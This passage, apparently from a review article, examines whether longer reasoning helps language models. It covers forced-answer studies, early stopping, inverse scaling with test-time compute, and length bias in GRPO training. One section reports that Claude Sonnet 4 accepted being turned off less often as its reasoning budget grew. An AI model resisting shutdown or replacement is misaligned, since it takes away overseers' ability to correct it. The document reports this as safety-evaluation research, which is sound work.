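Because Zhai and colleagues kept only correct traces, their study can reveal waste but not harm. Caldarella and colleagues looked for both. They tested five models that reason about images on six benchmarks, and two language models, Qwen3 and InternS1, on GPQA and AIME 2025. At each cut, they inserted a sentence in which the model announces that it has suddenly found the answer, and then opened the box for the final answer. On the image benchmarks, the first correct point often came before any reasoning. For the language models, the results were:

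| Model and benchmark | No trace | Full trace | Right at some cut | Steps in full trace | Steps if stopped at first correct point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 126 | 29 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 373 | 30 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177 | 31 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514 | 145 |

Taken at face value, these results mean that Qwen3 reached the right answer at some point on 91.7% of the AIME problems but didn't end with it on a third of them. On the image benchmarks, the models reached a right answer but didn't end with it on about 10% of questions.

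In one case, a model correctly counted six missing bricks in a picture, looked again, wrongly decided that two were missing on the right, and answered five. Caldarella and colleagues had another model classify the errors behind 4,842 cases like this, in which a correct answer was lost. Most were misreadings of the image or faulty logic, and few were calculation errors.

### Peaks in noisy curves

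The share of questions that a model answers correctly at one or more cuts is a poor measure of its ability, because every cut is another chance to guess right. Suppose a model guesses independently and at random among four options at each of 10 cuts. It will be right at least once on 94% of questions, but its final answer will be right on only 25%. The difference, 69% of questions, would look like harmful overthinking. Real answers change less from one cut to the next, so the effect is smaller, but Qwen3's GPQA traces had about 126 cuts each rather than 10.

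Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should matter most on multiple-choice questions, but losses were more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). This is a reasonable argument that guessing isn't the whole explanation. It would be stronger if the two kinds of question were equally hard and had traces of equal length, because a model has more chances in a longer trace both to find a right answer and to lose it.

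Guan and colleagues cut each trace about every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each cut to reduce the noise. For each trace, they found the cut with the highest share of correct answers, taking the earliest if there was a tie. They then measured the share of thinking tokens that came after this peak and how far accuracy fell from the peak to the end of the trace.

The models wrote an average of 8,281 thinking tokens, 64.3% of them after accuracy had peaked. That share ranged from 41.1% for GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for the larger Qwen3 model. By the end, accuracy had fallen an average of 9.0 points from its peak, with drops of 5.6 to 13.4 points across the models.

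With 16 answers per cut, measured accuracy is still very noisy. If the model's chance of answering correctly is exactly 50% at each of 32 cuts in a trace, about the average number here, the highest measured accuracy will average about 75%. Accuracy will then seem to fall by about 25 points on average, usually from a peak in the first half of the trace, even though that chance never changed.

Guan and colleagues checked how much their results depend on the number of answers per cut. The average loss would have been 11.1 points with 4 answers, 9.9 with 8 and 9.3 with 12. It was 9.0 with all 16, so it was still falling when they stopped. Plotted against $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of answers per cut, these figures lie almost exactly on a straight line. Extending the line to an unlimited number of answers gives a loss of about 7 points. This rough estimate suggests that noise accounts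 for perhaps 2 of the 9 points.

The loss also varied greatly by benchmark. It was smallest on MATH-500, at 1.8 points, even though that benchmark had the largest share of thinking after the peak, at 79%. On GPQA-Diamond, the loss was 17.0 points and the share was 61%. Part of the difference may again be noise, because a model that nearly always answers correctly has a flat curve near 100%, while one that splits its answers among four options has a curve with many accidental peaks.

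Guan and colleagues compared accuracy at neighboring cuts, a method that doesn't depend on choosing a peak. Early in a trace, another step raised accuracy more often than it lowered it. Later, most steps made no measurable difference. Among those that did, decreases became relatively more common, and in some ranges they outnumbered increases. This is good evidence that much late reasoning is wasteful, but weaker evidence that it lowers accuracy on average.

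### What a forced answer measures

A forced answer can overstate how much a model had worked out before its reasoning was cut, because some models continue reasoning in the answer. *OS-Pruner* (2026) found this in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On one problem, the shortened trace only recalled how to multiply polynomials, and the model did the multiplication in its answer. GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, gave only the final answer when told to. In *MedPsy* (2026), which tests small models on medical questions, the answers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model averaged 451 tokens when its thinking was unlimited and 677 when its thinking was cut off at 300 tokens.

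Guan and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens for each answer, which is plenty of room for a model to reason in the answer itself. With no thinking beforehand, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 81.6% of MATH-500, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved only 51.7%, even though it was the more accurate of the two with a full trace. The R1-Distill model probably worked the problems out in its answers. If so, reasoning before the answer helps more than their comparison suggests.

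The same habit may explain a result that otherwise conflicts with Qwen3-1.7B's steady improvement. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 barely changed from 256 thinking tokens upward, and concludes that the answer is effectively settled by then. To support that conclusion, one would need to check how much the model reasoned after the cut. An evaluator can count the answer's tokens toward the budget, or open the answer box directly, as Caldarella and colleagues did.

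A model that answers correctly when its reasoning is cut short may not have reached that answer before the cut. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) checked whether the right answer was already written in the shortened trace. On grade-school problems in several languages, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's early gains in accuracy came mainly from cases where it was not. The model may have worked the answer out internally without writing it down, or it may have guessed well without grounds to trust the guess. In the second case, a careful solver would also keep reasoning past the first point where a cut gives the right answer.

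Forced answers can also understate what the model could do with fewer tokens. A cut may fall in the middle of a calculation, as it did in the √242 example, and reinforcement learning doesn't ordinarily reward a model for being ready to answer at an arbitrary moment. A model that expects to have 1,000 tokens might plan differently from one that expects 5,000, and *Budget Internalization* (2026) finds that models trained under a tight token budget do better within it than models trained under a looser one. If cutting a trace lowers accuracy, the model needed the missing tokens for the way it was reasoning, but a model trained differently might not need them.

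Cutting traces short can still help to interpret a training run. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (2026) points out that comparing models at the same cut can distinguish a model that reasons better from one that merely stops at a different point, which a plot of final accuracy against trace length can't do. Suppose an early version of a model writes 1,000 tokens and a late version writes 5,000. If the late version is already more accurate when cut at 1,000 tokens, training has improved the reasoning itself, and length can't explain the whole gain. If it is no more accurate at that cut but improves over the next 4,000 tokens, the added length probably explains much of the gain, although the late version may also have learned to delay its conclusions.

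### Stopping without knowing the answer

The losses after the peak would matter less if software could stop each trace in time. Guan and colleagues used their record of which answers were right to calculate the highest accuracy that three kinds of stopping rule could achieve. Accuracy was 72.3% when every trace was allowed to finish.

| What the rule chooses | Highest possible accuracy | Token budget needed to match full traces |
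|---|---|---|
| For each question, a full trace or none | 73% | 71% |
| For each question, a token limit | 76% | 35% |
| For each trace, where to stop | 81% | 14% |

A real rule could reach these figures only by luck, because it would need the right answer, which the trace is meant to find. The 81% figure is also too high, for the reasons already given, because it comes from choosing the highest point on each noisy curve. Guan and colleagues adapted one published method of each kind to the same data, and all three fell short of the best possible result for their kind.

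A simple rule is to stop when the model's answer hasn't changed for several steps. Caldarella and colleagues tested this on the image benchmarks. Requiring five unchanged steps cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Requiring only two cut it to 5.1 steps and lowered accuracy to 63.2%. The rule cut the reasoning by about half or more but recovered none of the lost accuracy, presumably because wrong answers can stay unchanged for as many steps as right ones.

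They also report that stopping early with the five-step rule raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%. This is hard to reconcile with their definition. Accuracy plus the rate of harm gives the share of questions that the model got right at some point, which would be 76.6% for the full traces and 82.7% for the shortened ones. But a shortened trace can't contain a right answer that the full trace lacked, so the two rates can't have been measured in the same way on the same traces. Even so, the fall in accuracy is enough to show that the rule didn't solve the problem.

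Other ways of stopping early also lower accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' rule, which is based on signs such as hesitation and changing answers, kept 97% of peak accuracy with 60% of the computation. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), cutting traces at a point where the next token had been uncertain removed 67.4% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy by 8.6%. When questions need little reasoning, a fixed limit can be nearly as accurate as no limit. On *MedPsy*'s medical questions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 62.0% with at most 1,500 thinking tokens and 63.2% with no limit, although the limit cut off more than half of its traces.

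## Tasks on which more thinking lowers accuracy

Cutting a model's reasoning short usually lowers its accuracy on mathematics, science and programming questions, but a model might do better with less thinking on other tasks. When accuracy falls as a model reasons longer before it answers, researchers call the pattern inverse scaling in test-time compute.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to make accuracy fall as reasoning gets longer. They tested nine reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from Anthropic; o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI; and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

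### Requested lengths and natural lengths

In the controlled design, the team varied reasoning length by telling the model to use a certain number of thinking tokens, such as 1,024 or 4,096. They added a phrase such as "think harder" and told the model to use every token. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high effort levels instead. They ran every question three times at each setting, then averaged length and accuracy over all responses at that setting.

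In the natural design, the prompt doesn't mention a budget. Like Zeng and colleagues, the team took five responses to each question, ranked them by length and computed accuracy for each rank.

Only the controlled design is an intervention. In the natural design, confusion on a particular attempt can make a response both longer and wrong, which can create a trend between length and errors. Such confusion can't create a trend in the controlled design, because each average includes every response to a given request, regardless of length.

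The controlled design also has weaknesses. Requests for more thinking made traces longer, but the relation was modest, so the design could miss drops in accuracy that occur only at lengths the models didn't reach. For most of the models, the lowest setting turns thinking off and uses a different prompt, so a drop between that setting and the next may come from the change of mode. An instruction to use thousands of tokens on a trivial question may also make a model respond as if the question were hard.

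Gema and colleagues checked the last of these by giving the models a budget but telling them they didn't need to use all of it. On the counting task described next, the Claude models still became less accurate as the budget grew, although Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 did so only when the question contained several distractors. The insistent wording therefore doesn't explain the whole decline.

### Counting two pieces of fruit

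In the simplest task, the model has to count two things. In an example from Gema and colleagues, you have an apple and an orange, and a friend gives you a riddle in which there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a Navel. The model has to say how many fruits you have. The answer to every question in the set is 2. The team wrote 2,500 questions with one to five irrelevant mathematical statements and another 2,500 with irrelevant Python code.

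Claude Opus 4 answered nearly 100% of the questions in the mathematical version correctly when it used little or no reasoning. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% in both designs. When the distractor was code, accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled design and fell less in the natural one. The accuracy of the other two Claude models also fell on both versions in the controlled design.

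The other models didn't follow this pattern when asked to think more. With mathematical distractors, o3-mini and o3 stayed close to perfect at every length, while o4-mini, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B improved. With code distractors, all three OpenAI models improved but remained less accurate than Opus 4, even after its decline.

DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop in the study. When a question had five mathematical distractors, R1's shortest responses were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%. The drop appeared only in the natural design. When the team asked R1 to think more about the same questions, its accuracy showed no clear trend. If the extra reasoning itself had lowered accuracy by 40 points, requesting more of it should have lowered accuracy by at least a few, unless the requests changed R1's length too little to matter. More likely, R1 wrote its longest responses when the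 distractors had already confused it. R1's drop is therefore weak evidence that longer reasoning does harm, much weaker than Opus 4's smaller decline.

The reasoning traces suggest how accuracy falls. A model often starts on the irrelevant details, considers the simple answer, and then returns to the details and gets the question wrong. Models also tend to try to use every piece of information in the prompt, which helps on exam problems, where nearly every number matters.

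### Trivial questions that look like famous puzzles

Gema and colleagues suspected that some wording leads models to expect a hard problem, so they worded trivial questions to resemble well-known paradoxes. One question imitates the birthday paradox, the surprising fact that among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. It describes a room of *n* people with a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday, and the model must give the number of rooms, which is 1.

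Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate on these items as the requested budget grew. Their responses often began by naming the paradox, then applied its complicated solution. Adding distractors had lowered accuracy on the counting task but tended to raise it here, most of all for o3. The team thinks the extra material made the paradox harder to recognize. The increase supports their suspicion better than the traces alone do, because accuracy would have fallen if irrelevant text generally hurt the models.

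Models also make this mistake without a long trace. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 popular riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days later. Without an extended reasoning mode, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the originals correctly but only 50.7% of the altered versions. People answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions correctly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong.

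More thinking can also correct the mistake. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tests 11 models on logic puzzles and on versions changed to be as trivial as possible. Accuracy dropped sharply on the changed versions, and prompts asking for structured thinking reliably raised it but did not close the gap. Familiar wording causes the error in all three studies. The model and the prompt seem to determine whether further reasoning builds on the error or corrects it.

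### Predicting a student's grade

For a more realistic task, Gema and colleagues used a public dataset about students' lives. The model predicts a student's grade, between 0 and 10, from hours of study and sleep, stress level, and a few other facts. Study hours are by far the best predictor in the data, with a correlation of 0.73 with the grade, while the other facts carry little information.

With no reasoning, Opus 4's predictions depended mainly on study hours. As the requested reasoning budget grew, they depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and their errors became larger. Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini and R1 also got worse in the controlled design. Qwen3-32B improved, and the results for the other four models were too noisy to show a trend.

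Giving the models 8 or 16 examples of other students with their grades largely removed the problem. Predictions improved at every reasoning length, and eight of the nine models then did about equally well however long they reasoned. In their traces, they looked for the most similar students among the examples.

How much sleep matters compared with study depends on this particular group of students, and a model can't infer it from a prompt that doesn't contain that information. Longer reasoning can only produce plausible reasons to give each factor some weight. Examples supply the missing information. The decline may therefore be due less to long reasoning itself than to asking the model to reason without the information it needs.

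### Zebra puzzles

The last of the main tasks is solving zebra puzzles, which requires deduction. Each puzzle describes several people or objects in order, each with properties such as a job or a favorite drink, and gives clues that together determine every position. The model might be asked where the designer is. Gema and colleagues used 200 such puzzles, with grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8. They estimate that a direct solution takes about 100 tokens per cell, or 6,400 for the largest grid, well within the 16,000 available for reasoning.

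All nine models were less accurate in their longer responses in the natural design, but none showed a clear decline in the controlled design. When asked to think more, the three Claude models and o3-mini did better, though Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered. The other models' results were noisy.

Thus, for the same models on the same puzzles, longer reasoning appears to lower accuracy by one method and to raise it or leave it unchanged by the other. The team found that the shortest traces work through the clues systematically, while the longest test one hypothesis after another and repeatedly question earlier deductions. They suggest that an explicit budget may limit this behavior. A simpler explanation is that the longest traces are the ones that ran into a contradiction, like the bad starts in the two-start example, so the decline in the natural design doesn't show that the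 extra tokens lowered accuracy.

### How often accuracy fell

Gema and colleagues count a change in accuracy as a rise or a fall if it exceeds 2 percentage points and the confidence intervals don't overlap. They use a similar rule for errors in predicted grades. The table counts the nine models by these rules. It leaves out the grade task with examples, where nearly every result was flat.

| Task | Controlled: fell | Rose | Flat or noisy | Natural: fell | Rose | Flat or noisy |
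|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting, code distractors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Grades, no examples | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Zebra puzzles | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 15 | 20 | 0 | 16 |

The tasks were designed to make accuracy fall as reasoning grew longer. When the experimenter chose the length, accuracy rose about as often as it fell, and eight of the ten declines came from the three Claude models. When the models chose the length, accuracy fell with longer reasoning in 20 cases and never rose. This would be expected if models write longer responses when they have trouble on a particular attempt.

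The counts are approximate because the paper isn't always consistent. For example, it describes R1's controlled result on zebra puzzles as pronounced inverse scaling in one place and as flat to noisy in another. But moving a few results between columns wouldn't change the contrast between the designs.

Gema's team also tested arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K and a variant with irrelevant sentences added to the problems, and models remained highly accurate with extended reasoning. So an irrelevant sentence alone isn't enough to produce a decline. Ghosal and colleagues found a steep fall on GSM8K, but they repeatedly stopped small models from finishing, whereas Gema's team only asked for more thinking. Longer reasoning also caused little decline on tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones, so inverse scaling with model size and inverse scaling with reasoning length probably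 have different causes.

### Willingness to be turned off

Gema and colleagues also gave models 15 sets of questions about behavior that matters for AI safety. One set asks about self-preservation, for instance whether the model is okay with its developers unplugging it because they have built a better assistant. As the requested reasoning budget grew, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71% to 72% for R1.

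Most results on the other sets were flat or noisy, and the team singled out this one because its trend was clear. Sonnet 4 also often questioned whether its stated preference was real. These questions have no correct answer that a program could check, so the result isn't evidence about whether longer reasoning is useful computation, but it gives evaluators a reason to run safety tests at more than one reasoning length.

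### Beliefs about beliefs

Some of the largest declines since then come from tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* varies o3's effort setting on three such benchmarks. On HiToM, accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort to 69.3% at the highest. On the other two, ToMATO and ToMBench, effort made almost no difference.

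HiToM is the most complex of the three. In its stories, several characters move objects between containers and sometimes deceive each other. Its questions nest beliefs up to four levels deep, such as "Where does Ethan think that Olivia thinks that Jayden thinks the pumpkin is?" The paper concludes that long reasoning breaks down on problems this complex. It argues that models can check their intermediate steps in mathematics but have few ways to do so when reasoning about minds, so errors accumulate and replace good first guesses.

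A limit on output may explain much of this. The experiments capped responses at 2,048 tokens wherever the setting was adjustable. That is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, at four to five characters per token, and R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at that length. Many of them were probably cut off before R1 reached an answer. If the limit also covered o3's hidden reasoning, higher effort would have left fewer tokens for o3's answer, and accuracy would have fallen most on the hardest benchmark.

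The paper's other interventions fit this explanation too. Stopping the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after 1,500 thinking tokens and making it answer raised its accuracy on HiToM from 48.1% to 70.6%. Stopping R1-Distill-Qwen-32B once it had written "wait" too many times raised its accuracy from 57.1% to 70.1%. Both methods guarantee an answer when a longer trace might have hit the limit. Removing the multiple-choice options raised R1's accuracy from 54.9% to 69.1%. According to the paper, this suggests that the model had been matching options instead of deducing, but a trace that doesn't discuss a long list of options is also likely to be shorter.

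Long reasoning may still lower accuracy, and repeating the o3 test with a much higher limit would show how much of the decline remains. Some reasoning clearly helped. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, improved from 66.5% to 72.3% on HiToM when prompted to think step by step. With its reasoning mode turned off, Qwen3-32B improved from 52.5% to 64.7% with the same kind of prompt.

### Long sequences of exact steps

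Many tasks require a model to track something exactly through a long series of changes, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies this with puzzles in which the model must rearrange a row of items into a target order by swapping neighbors. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. For the 12 models tested, accuracy dropped below 50% at depths between 19 and 31.

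They explain the curve with an error rate that grows along the way. If the chance of a slip at step $i$ is $\epsilon_0 + ci$, the probability of getting through $d$ steps without one is at most about

$$e^{-\epsilon_0 d - c d^2/2}$$

For GPT-4o, they fit $\epsilon_0 = 0.02$ and $c = 0.001$, so the probability reaches 50% at about 22 steps, compared with about 35 at a constant error rate of 2%. They attribute the growth in the error rate to attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier text, becoming more spread out as the text gets longer. But they estimate that the spreading they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth that the fit requires.

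Guo and colleagues write that extended reasoning causes these failures, but their main experiment can't show that because it varies puzzle depth, not the amount of thinking. A puzzle at depth 30 needs at least 30 swaps, however briefly the model writes them down, and a model that stopped after 15 would fail every time. To show that longer reasoning causes the failures, they would have to vary its length on the same puzzles.

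A prompt that encouraged longer reasoning barely changed accuracy, with differences of +0.6 to +1.2 points. Telling the model how many swaps the shortest solution takes raised accuracy by 3.6 to 6.9 points. Giving the models a program that solves the puzzle helped much more, raising accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps from 17–42% to 76–94%. These results support handing long exact calculations to a program, but they don't support thinking less.

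On a related task, more thinking let a model solve much longer problems. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 on long chains of statements about which objects are in front of or behind others. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy by 20.6 points. At medium and high effort, the model was nearly perfect on chains of up to 1,024 statements, while at low effort it gave consistent answers to equivalent versions of a question only 78% of the time at that length. At 2,048 statements, the model at high effort solved 94% of the questions in their original wording but only 65% in an equivalent wording, even though no responses were cut off. Following a chain of relations is probably easier than tracking a row of items through many swaps, so the two results can both be right. But neither shows additional reasoning lowering accuracy.

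### Distractors in other tests and newer models

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) repeated the natural design, running each benchmark with and without distracting text in the prompt. Another model was instructed to write text that looked relevant but didn't change the correct answer. Without this text, longer responses were less accurate on two of the benchmarks reported and more accurate on two others, one of which tested multi-step questions over several documents. Longer responses were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model when the distracting text was included.

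The researchers decided which prompts contained distractors, so the distractors caused the change in the pattern, but that doesn't make the change an effect of length. The distracting text may lead some responses to follow it, and those would be both longer and more often wrong. Irrelevant text also doesn't always lengthen reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) finds that models often write far fewer reasoning tokens when the same problem comes after a long irrelevant passage or in the middle of an unrelated conversation.

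Small models that grade other models' answers provide better evidence that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, because the experimenter sets the token budget. In *SLMJury* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters judged solutions to a set of modified grade-school problems. Its accuracy was 96.0% with a budget of 10 tokens and 85.5% with a budget of 8,192. The additional errors were concentrated on solutions that were partly sound but ended in a wrong answer. With the larger budget, the judge retraced the solution's plausible steps and accepted its conclusion. On a different task, working out what a pronoun refers to, a larger budget raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 71.4% to 94.6%.

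For models released in 2026, the closest evidence comes from varying the effort setting on other difficult tasks, and it shows few clear declines. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests the judgment of AI agents that run experiments, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, while the older Sonnet 4.5 did not. The team preregistered this test, so they could not pick a favorable comparison afterwards. In *CLASHarness* (2026), where several agents come into conflict while using a computer, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7.0 points between low and high effort, and Opus 5 gained 1.7, which was not statistically significant. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a set of visual tasks, GPT-5.5's score rose only from 2.4% to 10.6% for almost a hundred times the cost, and Claude Fable 5 didn't improve at all.

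These results make it less likely that Claude models in general lose accuracy when they think more. They don't show whether the newer ones would still miscount two pieces of fruit, because none of these benchmarks makes an easy question look hard. An overall score can also rise while accuracy on some kinds of question falls. In *CaveBench*, OpenAI's Sol scored much higher overall with more effort. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on questions about driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on questions about stress patterns in a loaded material. There were ten questions of each kind, so the fall amounts to two questions and could be chance.

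### What misleading tasks have in common

In the clearest cases of inverse scaling, the model already has a good answer before it starts to reason. Opus 4 counts the fruit correctly without thinking, and the small judge is right 96% of the time with 10 tokens. Because most answers are already right, further thinking has more chances to introduce errors than to fix them, as with forced revisions on an easy benchmark.

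The prompt in these cases also contains something tempting to think about, such as a probability, a famous paradox, or a plausible solution with a wrong ending. The model has no easy way to discover its mistake. Someone who solves an equation can check the result by substituting it back in, but nothing in the fruit question shows that the 61% was irrelevant. Zebra puzzles and sequences of swaps have no obvious first answer, and their answers can be checked, which may be why asking for more thinking did no clear harm there.

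Such tasks also arise in ordinary use. People paste long documents into prompts, and search tools return pages only loosely related to the question. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee and colleagues found that adding irrelevant or misleading text lowered average scores by between 8% and 81%, depending on the model and the kind of text. These drops show the effect of the added text, not of longer reasoning about it. Gema and colleagues searched for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, and found them only after standard benchmarks had failed to show the effect. A search like this can show that such tasks exist, but not how common they are.

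Whether the tokens added in training help on balance depends partly on how often a model encounters misleading questions. If the added reasoning raised accuracy by 5 points on ordinary questions and lowered it by 10 on misleading ones, a model would gain 4.7 points overall when 2% of its questions were misleading. Overall accuracy would fall only if more than a third were misleading. Such questions hardly matter for a model that only solves mathematics problems, but they might for one that constantly reads search results.

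### Whether training on mathematics and code is to blame

Mathematics and programming problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers or conditions. A model that earns rewards on thousands of them could well learn to keep reasoning until it has used everything in the prompt. Gema and colleagues similarly suggest that current training may reward recognizing known problems over analyzing the question. This is plausible, but they tested only finished models, so their results don't show which habits came from reinforcement learning and which the models already had. The riddle results, obtained without extended reasoning, suggest that at least part of the weakness comes from memorized text.

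Training can also reduce the problem. Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning on questions that included distractors, rewarding only correct outcomes. Its average score on prompts with the most misleading text rose from 24.6 to 31.5, and to 33.4 with an additional reward for identifying the helpful information. So reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make models easier to distract, and part of the weakness may arise because the usual training problems lack distractors.

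A developer could test whether a particular training run has made its model worse in this way by giving an early and a late version the same misleading questions at several requested reasoning lengths. If added thinking lowers the late version's accuracy more than the early one's, the run has probably taught a habit that does harm outside mathematics and code, even if longer reasoning is useful there. If accuracy falls equally in both versions, the weakness was present before the reasoning got longer.

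## Checking whether the training objective favours length

Experiments on a finished model can show whether its reasoning tokens help, but not why it learned to write so many. One possible cause is the training objective, the formula that turns rewards into changes in the model's weights. Even when the reward doesn't depend on length, the objective can act more strongly on short responses than on long ones. In that case, some of the increase in response length during training may come from the formula and would have happened even if the extra tokens were useless.

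### The GRPO objective

For each question, GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses, $o_1, \dots, o_G$. It then changes the weights to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\ell_i}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}\Big]$$

where each token contributes

$$m_{i,t} = \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over questions and sampled responses.
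- $\ell_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens. The first sum runs over the responses in the group, and the second over the tokens $t$ of each response.
- $A_i$ is the response's advantage, its reward relative to the group's mean, in standard deviations.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. It starts at 1, and reaches 1.1 once training has made the token 10% more likely.
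- "clip" keeps this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is typically about 0.2. Together with "min", it removes the incentive to move a token's probability much further than that in one update.

Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

When the rewards are 1 and 0 and $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, the advantages simplify to

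$$A_i = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}\ \text{ if correct}, \qquad A_i = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}\ \text{ if incorrect}$$

If the responses are all correct or all incorrect, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so the push on each token is $A_i/\ell_i$, ignoring the factor $1/G$ shared by all responses. The total push on a response is therefore $A_i$ whatever its length, and each token in a longer response gets a smaller share.

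Suppose a model gives one correct and one incorrect response at 200 tokens, and one correct and one incorrect response at 800. Because half of the group is correct, the advantages are +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the incorrect ones.

| Response | Length | Advantage | Push per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 200 | +1 | +0.005 |
| Correct, long | 800 | +1 | +0.00125 |
| Incorrect, short | 200 | −1 | −0.005 |
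| Incorrect, long | 800 | −1 | −0.00125 |

Training encourages each token of the short success four times as strongly as each token of the long one. It also discourages each token of the long error a quarter as strongly as each token of the short one.

### Removing the division

Liu and colleagues argue that this teaches a model to respond briefly when it is right and at length when it is wrong. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes two divisions. The first is by response length, which they replace in the code with division by a constant, such as the maximum length. The second is by the standard deviation in the advantage, which gives extra weight to questions that the model solves almost always or almost never. With one correct response out of 16, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the advantages by about 4.1, compared with 2 when half are correct.

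They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on competition problems with GRPO and Dr. GRPO separately, then tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. At first, response length rose along with reward under both. Once the reward was rising more slowly, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while the length of Dr. GRPO's stayed under control. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's incorrect responses were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was similar.

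Length grew with reward early in the run even without the division, so the length bias can't explain all the growth. It best explains the part that continued after reward gains had slowed. The early growth could have been useful computation, though it could also have included padding that happened to accompany correct answers.

Because Dr. GRPO removes both terms at once, the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from the division by length. Some further evidence suggests that the correction causes little loss of accuracy. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B only on its correct responses or only on its incorrect ones. Training on correct responses gave an AIME 2024 score of 34.0% with standard GRPO and 33.7% with the corrected version. Training on incorrect responses gave 35.0% and 33.2%.

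Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters after extra training on mathematical text. Under GRPO, its accuracy and length rose together, which is easy to mistake for the emergence of long reasoning. Dr. GRPO limited the growth in length. Liu and colleagues also found that the base model behind R1-Zero already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning, and that R1-Zero's responses with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

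Unlike GRPO, the older algorithm PPO has no division by response length in its published formula. But Liu and colleagues found the division in all five of the popular open-source PPO implementations they inspected (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero). They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every text block has the same length and the division makes no difference. Two of these projects had reported that responses grew under PPO, as R1-Zero's did under GRPO, so their results aren't independent evidence that the growth comes from better reasoning.

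Dividing by length does serve a purpose. *VL Norm* (2025) measured the variance of the updates from individual responses and found that it grows roughly in proportion to response length, so long responses make training noisier. It suggests that this is why GRPO and similar methods adjust for length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes Dr. GRPO as reducing bias but increasing variance.

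### Which responses get longer

If the division causes the growth, incorrect responses should lengthen more than correct ones. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) checked this by plotting the lengths of the two separately. They trained another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Correct responses became slightly longer. Incorrect ones shortened at first and then lengthened substantially.

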